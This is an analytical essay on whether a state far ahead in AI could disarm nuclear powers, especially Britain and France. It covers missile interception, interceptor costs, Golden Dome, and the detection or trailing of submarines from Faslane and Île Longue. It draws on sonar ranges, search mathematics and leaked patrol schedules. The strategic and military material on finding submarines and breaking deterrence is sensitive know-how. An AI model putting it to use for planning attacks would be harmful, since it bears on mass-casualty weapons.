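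The same month, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argued that whether the most capable AI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds it first. They were unsure that it would, because nuclear weapons can work with 1950s technology and are not connected to networks that a hacker could enter.

In an article for *Foreign Affairs* and an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker could destroy the whole force before it fires, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles that survive.

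Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has made a much more detailed case that AI could open these routes. He published a long essay in 2026, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, and a shorter article in June, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. His scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, requires AI to automate most programming and routine office work, but not to be superintelligent. He thinks this automation would make satellites, missiles and interceptors far cheaper and quicker to build. He believes only the United States and China could attempt this, because Russia has no significant AI industry. For Europe, the argument is therefore mainly about China or a hostile United States, and only indirectly about Russia.

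### Destroying or silencing the force

Pimpale considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in places the attacker already knows, such as silos, airfields and ports. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a reply. The attacker would still have to find the defender's few submarines at sea, perhaps with satellites and underwater drones.

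He also thinks more accurate missiles would make leaders more willing to attack. To destroy a hardened silo, an attacker needs about 5 kilotons if half its missiles land within 50 metres of the target, but only 0.3 kilotons if half land within 10 to 15 metres. Smaller explosions would produce much less fallout, and he estimates that deaths could fall from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate is for remote silos, which Britain and France do not have. Their submarine bases are near Glasgow and Brest, so attacking those bases could kill many more people than he suggests.

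Cutting communications alone would be an unreliable way to disarm a country. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI-assisted cyberattacks were the most plausible method, but nuclear powers use several separate networks, and an attacker could not test its malware on the real ones without risking discovery. Pimpale also doubts that anyone could hack such a system outright, though an attacker might confuse or delay it long enough to hit more weapons. Britain has prepared for the loss of its government by giving each missile submarine a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

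### Where a defence can hit a missile

Interception is central to Pimpale's argument because it can make up for failures on the other two routes. If the attack misses a submarine, the attacker has to stop the missiles that submarine fires. The table shows the three phases of flight in which a defence can try to hit a long-range missile.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | What hinders it |
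|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3 to 5 minutes | a bright target, with all warheads and decoys still on board | interceptors must already be near the launch site |
| Midcourse: coasting through space | about 20 minutes | more time, and one base can cover a large area | the missile has released its warheads and decoys |
| Terminal: re-entering the atmosphere | under 30 seconds | air slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads | each battery protects only a small area |

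The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads in midcourse. Pimpale gives each one a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Four fired at the same warhead would have a 96 per cent chance if their failures were independent, but a decoy that fooled one could fool all four. At four per warhead, the 44 could engage 11 warheads, while one British submarine carries about 40. Russia's system defends only Moscow, and China has no known nationwide system.

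Earlier American plans for a national missile defence failed mainly because of their cost and the growth of the Soviet arsenal. When work on the Nike Zeus interceptor began in the late 1950s, planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet missiles. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. A much smaller system, Safeguard, was fully operational in North Dakota in 1975 and shut down the following year. Brilliant Pebbles, a 1987 proposal for 10,000 interceptors in orbit, ended in 1993.

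### Decoys, salvoes and interceptors in orbit

Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real warhead. If a missile releases five warheads and 20 decoys, a defence that cannot tell them apart has to attack all 25 objects. At four interceptors per object, it needs 100 interceptors to stop one missile. Extra decoys usually cost much less than extra interceptors.

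AI could help sort warheads from decoys by combining data from many sensors. Pimpale also proposes firing laser pulses at each object, since a pulse would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Winter-Levy points out that an AI system would need reliable data on enemy decoys to learn from. Other countries have good reason to hide that data, and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

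A defence can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning. If the missile is launched from deep inside enemy territory or from an unknown part of the ocean, the interceptors would have to be in orbit already. Each interceptor circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is out of reach of any given launch site for most of that time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, therefore estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

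A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose an interceptor can travel 480 kilometres in the two minutes it has to reach a rising missile. A circle of that radius covers about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface, so the defence needs about 700 evenly spread interceptors to keep one within reach of the launch site, and 1,400 to keep a second there in case the first misses. If the missile burns out after only one minute of that time, the interceptor can travel half as far and the defence needs four times as many interceptors.

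Salvoes increase the number of interceptors needed, because each interceptor works only once. Pimpale supposes that if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten fired from the same place would take 100,000. That is right if all ten launch at once, but he assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute. An interceptor in low orbit travels about 450 kilometres in that time, so fresh interceptors would come into range between launches. The defence might therefore need far fewer than 100,000 against a single submarine.

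### Whether AI could make interceptors cheap enough

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country with the missiles can win a building race while spending a tenth as much as its rival. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the country with the missile defence gains the advantage.

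That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but in the same article Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have an advantage.

His evidence does not support even a tenfold fall in costs. He looks at the spending of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent, and sales, legal work and administration take another 21 or 22 per cent. He expects AI to do much of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets, including welding, assembly and materials. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall to roughly a third to a half of their present level. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching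 by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale replies that the parts these companies buy are expensive partly because of their suppliers' research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. AI could therefore save money at every level of the supply chain. But star trackers are also expensive because manufacturers make few of them. A programme that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread the research cost over all of them, with or without AI, so the savings from mass production and automation would partly overlap.

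His other evidence is a 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues of how exposed each industry is to AI. Aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile, but the index does not measure how much money AI would save.

Rocket prices offer more support for his case. SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries cargo to low orbit for about $2,900 a kilogram, compared with about $12,900 for the Antares, whose manufacturer also builds the launch vehicle for American interceptors. AI probably had little to do with that gap. A tenfold saving on products that defence contractors now sell at high prices therefore seems possible if an efficient manufacturer also has help from capable AI, but a hundredfold saving looks much less likely.

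The cost ratio is far worse for interceptors in orbit. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors at $100,000 each and half for launching them. He wants them to stop ten missiles fired from one place, so the defender would pay about $2 billion per missile. A real submarine missile costs far more than $1 million but far less than $2 billion. The constellation is plausible because a superpower could afford $20 billion, even though the interceptors would cost far more than the missiles they stop.

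### What Golden Dome has built, spent and tested

These prices can be compared with estimates for Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in May 2025. On 12 May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent estimates, estimated that such a shield would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest expense would be 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched almost together, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts their average cost at $22 million each. Drag from the upper atmosphere would limit their life to about five years, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year.

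The table compares three estimates of how many interceptors in orbit it takes to stop one missile.

| Estimate | Missiles to stop | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 10, launched almost together | 7,800 | 780 |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | 1 Hwasong-18 | more than 1,600 | more than 1,600 |
| Pimpale | 10 from one place | 100,000 | 10,000 |

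Pimpale's estimate calls for the most interceptors, 100,000, but assumes by far the lowest price, $100,000 each, which is less than one two-hundredth of the CBO's figure. If AI made the CBO's interceptor ten times cheaper, each would cost $2.2 million. Buying 100,000 at that price would cost $220 billion before launch, and replacing a fifth of them each year would add $44 billion a year. Buying only the CBO's 7,800 would cost about $17 billion before launch. A shield against ten missiles could therefore become affordable even if Pimpale is wrong about the $100,000 interceptor.

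The CBO's figures are uncertain too. It called its design "one illustrative approach", according to Hussein (2026), and did not have the Pentagon's plan. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says the system will cost $185 billion. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told Congress outside groups arrive at very large numbers by multiplying the price of older systems. Payload notes that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system than the CBO assumed.

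Congress gave the Golden Dome programme $24.4 billion in 2025. By November 2026 it had committed all of that money to contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), though contractors had not necessarily spent it. The Pentagon wants a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and the whole system by 2035. It asked for about $17.5 billion more for 2027, but Senate appropriators proposed only about $9.8 billion. Guetlein had warned in August that uncertain funding was already putting the programme at risk.

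Much less hardware has been demonstrated. Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation does not yet exist. The first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman also completed ground tests in August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The programme's deputy director said in November that its command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but officials have released few details. There seems to be no public report of an American space-based interceptor hitting a missile.

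Senators were not reassured at a hearing in September, where Angus King said that protection for the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be left out (Novelly 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

China may be developing similar weapons. In October 2026 its satellite Shiyan-33 reportedly fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Nobody has said publicly whether it hit, and the tracking company LeoLabs found too little evidence to clearly link the satellite's movements to such a test. Even if the shot succeeded, China would still need thousands more interceptors to build a missile shield.

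### Why Britain and France look more exposed

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks the nuclear powers by how hard they would be for an American AI leader to disarm. The leader probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could strengthen its arsenal while its existing weapons still protected it. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little ability to compete in AI. The smaller nuclear powers, including Britain and France, would be much easier to disarm because they have few warheads and few ways to deliver them.

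The number of missiles involved supports this ranking. The two submarines that Britain and France could count on after a surprise attack carry 32 missiles between them. In the late 1950s, American planners thought they could defend the whole United States against a force of about that size. The Soviet Union made that plan obsolete by building hundreds more missiles, which Britain and France could not afford to do.

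The lack of variety also makes an attack simpler. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the victim from firing before the attack lands, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept what survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have no silos or mobile launchers, so an attacker would need to do only four of the six.

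A cost-exchange ratio that favours missiles would not protect a small nuclear power much either. If France spent another $1 billion on missiles and the AI leader had to spend ten times as much to counter them, that $10 billion would still be little more than 1 per cent of annual US defence spending.

Neither Britain nor France has a leading AI industry that could help it respond. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The two countries' alliances offer some protection, because an attacker might have to neutralise several nuclear forces at once. Pimpale acknowledges this but mostly sets aside the smaller powers for lack of space, saying that similar tactics would work against them. Whether they would work depends largely on how well British and French submarines can hide.

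### The reply of Winter-Levy and Lalwani

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could improve parts of a disarming strike, but doubt that a state could ever be confident enough to launch one. The attacker would have to destroy several kinds of weapons almost simultaneously, and could not rehearse against the real targets because a rehearsal could look like the start of a war.

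If an attack depends on five separate tasks, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, all five succeed only 77 per cent of the time, so the attack fails almost one time in four. This part of the reply is weaker for Britain and France because disarming them involves fewer tasks. With three tasks, the chance of failure is about one in seven. If missile defences then stopped all the surviving missiles in four cases out of five, the chance of failure would fall to about 3 per cent. An attacker could also test interceptors on its own missiles, although not on British or French decoys.

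A 3 per cent chance of losing several cities would still deter most leaders, and none of them could be sure the chance was only 3 per cent. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might reasonably doubt it, and to attack would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had used before. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

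Pimpale answers that an AI leader could build its satellites and interceptors openly and let its rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. It would not have to attack, so its president would not have to trust the system completely. The rival's leaders would also doubt whether any of their missiles would get through. But Winter-Levy's example of North Korea suggests that such pressure has limits. The United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot make it give way on matters it cares about enough.

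Threatened states would also adapt. Russia and China could hide mobile launchers by covering roads with netting, which is cheap and needs no advanced AI. Britain and France have no such launchers, but they could use decoys or find other ways to deliver a warhead. The political scientist James Fearon believes that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures (summarised in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Goldstein and Salib warn that some countermeasures, such as giving more people the authority to launch or setting weapons to fire automatically, would make an accidental war more likely.

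Specialists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy the whole arsenal. Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in destroying 90 per cent of it, since the remainder could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The American view is more worrying for small nuclear powers, because a tenth of the British and French stockpiles combined is only about 50 warheads, compared with 440 for Russia, and missile defences could intercept some of those.

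### How fast AI improves and how fast states can build

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Pimpale would largely agree. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike, and he expects it to overcome new countermeasures faster than its rivals could introduce them.

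Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* why that could be too fast for the defender. Two of them work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that defence planners have relied on science advancing about as fast as governments build weapons, and that AI will end that match. The first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take about 11 years to build, and even a modest change to a warhead typically takes ten.

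Pimpale's evidence on AI is already out of date. He wrote in 2026 that AI could complete one-hour programming tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and expected it to manage tasks of several days by the early 2030s. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Pimpale also reported a common view that AI lacked creativity in research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on a set of AI research tasks. In November, according to Understanding AI, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859.

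AI has improved less evenly at the physical side of engineering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested ideas, while about 25 per cent reported a shrinking one. They conclude that faster research moves the bottleneck to later stages such as testing, and an interceptor needs a great deal of testing.

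The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a state gained a decisive lead in 2027, Pimpale's two to five years would end between 2029 and 2032, sooner than most of his own scenario.

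In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how soon AI has large effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Missile defence involves both kinds of task. A computer can check whether guidance software works in a simulation, but nobody can check before a war whether the software will recognise a decoy that the enemy has kept secret.

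Current programmes fit their view better. Golden Dome is due to take about a decade, even though it began with political support and plenty of money. Motor problems delayed America's next ground-based interceptor by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). These programmes began before the AI advances of late 2026, so they may be a poor guide to what a government could do with much better AI in 2030. But Pimpale himself accepts that AI cannot speed up research indefinitely if people must still run the experiments, and that factories and rocket launches would determine when the weapons were ready.

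An attacker would also need a lead of at least two years, according to Pimpale, who puts the American lead over China at about seven months. He expects that gap to grow if AI helps to improve itself and governments start guarding its secrets. For Britain and France, however, the relevant gap is between them and the state that threatens them. The United States and China could stay almost level with each other while both are years ahead of Europe.

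Other countries would notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond. Winter-Levy considers a software breakthrough one of the more plausible ways for a dangerous gap to open, because the AI leader could become much better at locating its rivals' weapons by analysing data it was already collecting, and they might not notice.

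## Can British and French missile submarines still hide?

Britain and France would have more to lose than any other nuclear power if a state far ahead in AI learned to find submarines. All of Britain's warheads and about five-sixths of France's are for submarine missiles. A surprise attack might leave each country with only one boat, protected mainly because the enemy doesn't know where it is. Published research suggests that a boat in the deep Atlantic will stay very hard to find for many years. It gives less reason for confidence about boats leaving port, and about fleets so small that losing one boat at sea could halve the force.

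### Why a submarine is hard to find

Seawater absorbs radio waves and most light, so satellites cannot see a submarine deep under water. Sound travels much further, which is why navies rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which works even against a silent boat. But the boat can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to avoid the searcher.

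*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that better sensors alone do not solve the problem of finding submarines, because searching an ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. Software that made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour, perhaps without a single submarine nearby. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but the software would also miss faint signals, which are most of what a modern missile submarine gives off.

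The submarine also moves, so it may enter water that has already been searched. If searchers need time T to sweep an area once, they would find a stationary submarine by time T, but the chance that they have found a randomly moving one after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). That is 63 per cent after one sweep, 95 per cent after three and 99 per cent after about four and a half.

Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres of sea for five Chinese or Russian missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres, and its crew knows which fifth of the area its target is in. One sweep still takes 63 days. After about 180 days, the attack submarines have a 95 per cent chance of having found any particular missile submarine, but only a 77 per cent chance of having found all five.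 The example favours the hunters because it leaves out false alarms, decoys and any attempt to hunt them in return.

### What each method measures

The range at which passive sonar can detect a submarine depends heavily on the submarine's speed, and missile submarines patrol slowly. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of American sensors in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, which estimated that an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres.

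AI can help detect submarines by picking out the faint pattern of a pump or propeller from background noise, and it might also help identify the vessel. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, says passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. Stefanick reports the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. Published algorithms still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and the oceans are getting noisier.

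**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits to measure very small changes in the field, could detect it from 6 kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 216 times as sensitive to detect the same submarine at 6 kilometres as at one, and 125,000 times as sensitive at 50 kilometres. Stefanick adds that decoys imitating a submarine's magnetic field could easily fool a very sensitive sensor.

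A moving submarine leaves a wake, and some of the disturbance may reach the surface, where satellite radar might detect it. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, can record the surface at night and through cloud. In Chinese simulations, the radar could identify a wake in the right conditions, but the chance of doing so fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Stefanick found no evidence that any such radar could reliably detect missile submarines on patrol without producing too many false alarms.

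A satellite could search for submarines by shining a laser into the sea and measuring the light that bounces back, a method known as lidar. Pimpale says lidar can currently reach a depth of about 200 metres and that China is working on reaching 500. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a passing submarine often enough to detect it. Any other object 10 metres across could look the same, and cloud would block the laser.

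Underwater drones are cheaper than attack submarines, so a navy could use many more of them. But they would struggle to follow a submarine for weeks, because batteries run down, diesel engines are noisy, and a drone that calls for a replacement may give itself away. If drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, which Stefanick considers generous, a navy would need about 100,000 of them to have one ready everywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is testing two drone designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. A longer range would mean fewer drones in port or in transit, but it would not let them communicate quietly over greater distances.

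### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 a team led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University concluded that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, giving this a probability of 75 per cent. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Williams 2020), written by a member of the team, describes how they reached that answer. Specialists in fields from marine science to nuclear physics broke the question into a hierarchy of smaller ones, collected evidence on each, and judged what the evidence suggested and how far to trust it. They then combined these judgements using subjective logic, a method for reasoning with uncertain opinions.

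Williams calls the model inherently subjective and expects new evidence to change its results. The method is a reasonable way to organise expert opinion about a distant future. But it does not show that any particular sensor could find a submarine at a useful distance, and its conclusion depends on which developments the team thought to include.

Stefanick used the mathematics of search and tracking, together with published American, Chinese and Russian technical work, to examine what a navy would need at each step from first detecting a missile submarine to tracking it continuously. He concluded that new technology would help to protect these submarines more than it helped to hunt them, and that they would remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. His main reason is that defenders can use the same sensors and drones close to home, where they can supply the equipment from shore and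 use active sonar freely.

The most recent of these studies is also the most sceptical about new sensors. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gains are incremental. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. In a talk on this research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he said he surveyed the technologies people worry about most, using order-of-magnitude calculations, which are accurate only to within a factor of about ten. He discounts quantum and advanced acoustic sensors because they do not address the present technical limits on detection, and satellites and lasers because they would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

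Stefanick's forecast and the Australian one could both be right, because Stefanick's 20 years end in about 2045, before the decade in the Australian forecast. Sanchez's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the Australian forecast. His method makes his conclusion more credible, because even a rough calculation that is off by a factor of ten can rule out a sensor that is a thousand times too weak.

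Other writers expect the oceans to become transparent much sooner. Asia Times reports a forecast by the researcher Stupples that AI could do this in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for RUSI, respond that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target vessels sound.

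China is trying to connect seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites through its "Transparent Ocean" programme, with AI combining the results. Horowitz, who told an American congressional commission about it in February 2026, says the system is still in development. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is difficult. He is more worried about the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, where China can lay sensors close to home. China would find it much harder to build the same network in the North Atlantic.

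All these studies rely on public information, and navies keep their best methods secret. In the 1980s the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines closely, and an American admiral later said his navy knew exactly where they were. A British or French government could likewise be wrong to believe its submarines are hidden, although there is no public sign that it is.

### One or two boats and two known ports

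Stefanick assessed only the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, but the physical limits he describes apply equally to British and French boats, which can also hide in the open Atlantic. If ten attack submarines with the speed and detection range in his example searched 10 million square kilometres of the open Atlantic for one boat, a single sweep would take 208 days. They would need about 20 months for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, while a French patrol lasts about 70 days.

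By the same calculation, if AI doubled sonar's detection range to 20 kilometres, the search would still take about ten months. If AI increased the range fivefold, to 50 kilometres, the search would take about four months, and a British boat on a 200-day patrol would be in some danger. But the original assumption of 10 kilometres may already be too high for boats this quiet. The British and French submarines that collided in 2009 apparently failed to detect each other at much shorter range.

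The number of boats matters more once searchers have some chance of finding them. In Stefanick's example, searchers have a 63 per cent chance of finding any one boat in about 60 days. Their chance of finding all five boats in that time is about 10 per cent, but it would be 40 per cent if there were two. According to a summary of Sanchez's article from Harvard's Belfer Center, the new technologies pose no meaningful near-term threat to "currently survivable" forces. British and French forces probably qualify because their boats are quiet, but a force with one or two boats at sea can fail after a single accident or lucky detection.

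An enemy could avoid most of the search by waiting outside the ports. Every British patrol starts from Faslane in Scotland and every French one from Île Longue in Brittany. Departures are sometimes easy to see. Army Recognition describes a video of a British missile submarine leaving Faslane on 12 April 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) report in *French nuclear weapons, 2025* that French submariners accidentally revealed patrol schedules by sharing their runs on the fitness app Strava.

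Knowing when a boat leaves is much easier than following it. Passive sonar mainly gives the direction of a sound, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Stefanick considers this unreliable unless the pursuer can stay quiet at a higher speed than its target. American submarines had that advantage over Soviet ones in the Cold War. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet navy probably saw trailing Western missile submarines as a "risky and unworkable scheme".

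The defender can also check whether its own submarine is being followed, a practice known as delousing. The submarine passes over friendly sensors, which then detect anything behind it. France already protects its missile submarines with attack submarines, frigates, patrol aircraft and minesweepers. Stefanick's argument that defenders have the advantage near home therefore applies to the waters off Scotland and Brittany too, provided that Britain and France have enough working ships and aircraft.

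The United States would probably be harder to hide from than China. The British and American navies have worked together for decades, so the US Navy probably knows much more than China does about how British submarines sound and operate. France has kept its force more separate, which gives it some protection against a hostile United States.

### If AI speeds up the research

Stefanick assumes that the countries hiding submarines and those hunting them will improve their technology at roughly the same pace. Pimpale disputes this. He accepts that better technology might favour the defender if both sides had it, but argues that a country leading in AI could get many years ahead of its rival in technology. Britain and France might then have to hide their submarines from sensors about two decades more advanced than their decoys.

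Sanchez's finding that satellites and lasers would need implausible advances rests partly on a judgement about how quickly research can move, which AI could make out of date by speeding up research. AI is less likely to overturn his findings on quantum and acoustic sensors, because a more sensitive microphone still picks up the noise of waves and ships. Stefanick also cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can fail when there are too many false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. A better program could tolerate more noise but could not recover information the sensors never collected.

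Stefanick and Sanchez may both underestimate what AI can do with the information sensors do collect. The Pentagon cleared Stefanick's paper for publication in February 2024, and Sanchez based his view of AI on capabilities shown in published research. AI has improved greatly since 2024. The systems of late 2026 might get much more from old recordings than published algorithms have, but they would still need recordings of the right submarines to learn from.

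Pimpale thinks submarines would keep their advantage over sonar alone, even if signal processing improved a great deal. His case for detecting them depends on combining sonar, magnetic sensors, radar, lasers and drones, none of which he considers decisive alone. He argues that most of the necessary improvements are in software, so an AI leader might build a useful system in two to four years. He also mentions detecting the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits, which no shielding can stop, but does not know whether a practical detector is physically possible.

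Combining weak sensors helps only if their errors differ. Radar and lasers, for example, could both miss a boat that is deep enough. Pimpale points out that an attacker could wait for a clear day before relying on lasers. With only two boats to find, the attacker might need just two gaps in the clouds, but the gaps would have to be over the boats at nearly the same time, and the boats would have to be shallow enough for the lasers to detect them.

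Stefanick is more convincing about building times. Even with advanced AI doing most of the design work, he expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven years, compared with a year or two for a satellite. Britain and France could not build quieter boats in time to counter a new sensor, but they could change their patrol areas, go deeper or deploy decoys much sooner. Russia is developing a drone called Surrogat to imitate a submarine, and Stefanick notes that a simple acoustic decoy could play a recording of a real one. Generative AI could make the imitation more realistic.

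The attacker would have to manufacture its sensors in large numbers, which Pimpale calls the biggest uncertainty in his argument. Thousands of satellites and drones would also be hard to hide, although a government could disguise some as civilian equipment. The open ocean therefore seems likely to protect submarines for at least several years after a state takes a large lead in AI. Stefanick's figure of 20 years is much less certain if one country's research moves several times faster than everyone else's.

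### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that an AI leader overcame most of these problems and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each boat at sea. That is far worse for the submarines than Stefanick or Sanchez expects, though better than the Chinese articles claim. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of n boats survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with a case where a single method has a 90 per cent chance of finding every boat and otherwise finds none.

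| Boats at sea | At least one survives if losses are independent | At least one survives if one method finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% |

Extra boats help if the enemy has to find each one separately, but not if a single method can find them all. Following boats from port is closer to the first case, because the enemy has to succeed at both Faslane and Île Longue. A satellite that could detect submarines anywhere in the Atlantic would be closer to the second. British and French boats differ in design and sound, so one method is less likely to work equally well against all of them.

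If one French submarine survives and launches all of its roughly 80 warheads, missile defences that stop 95 per cent of them would let through four on average. Defences that stop 99 per cent would let through an average of 0.8, and the chance that none arrives would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. France could reduce that chance to 38 per cent by adding one warhead to each of the boat's 16 missiles. For a British boat with 40 warheads, the chance that none arrives would be 67 per cent against the same defences.

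These percentages are based on each interception being a separate event, but interceptors can fail together. A defence that usually stopped everything but failed completely one time in 20 would also stop 95 per cent of warheads on average. An attacker relying on that defence would run a 5 per cent risk of 80 nuclear explosions. The number of missiles matters too, because a defence that hits them before they release their warheads has fewer targets to hit. According to SIPRI, each British boat carried no more than eight missiles, half its capacity, under limits Britain set in 2010.

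The next table shows the combined effect of the two threats if the enemy has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each boat and its defences stop 99 per cent of the warheads from any boat that survives.

| Force at sea | Chance that at least one warhead arrives |
|---|---|
| One French and one British boat | 9% |
| The same boats with twice as many warheads | 13% |
| Two French and two British boats with the usual loads | 17% |

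Doubling the number of boats at sea helps more than doubling the warheads on the same boats, because the enemy then has more boats to find as well as more warheads to stop. With two boats, no number of warheads could raise the chance of a successful retaliatory strike above 19 per cent, the chance that at least one boat survives to fire. But if a single detection method finds either all the boats or none, each change raises the chance of a successful strike from 7 to 9 per cent.

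### Which measures answer which threat

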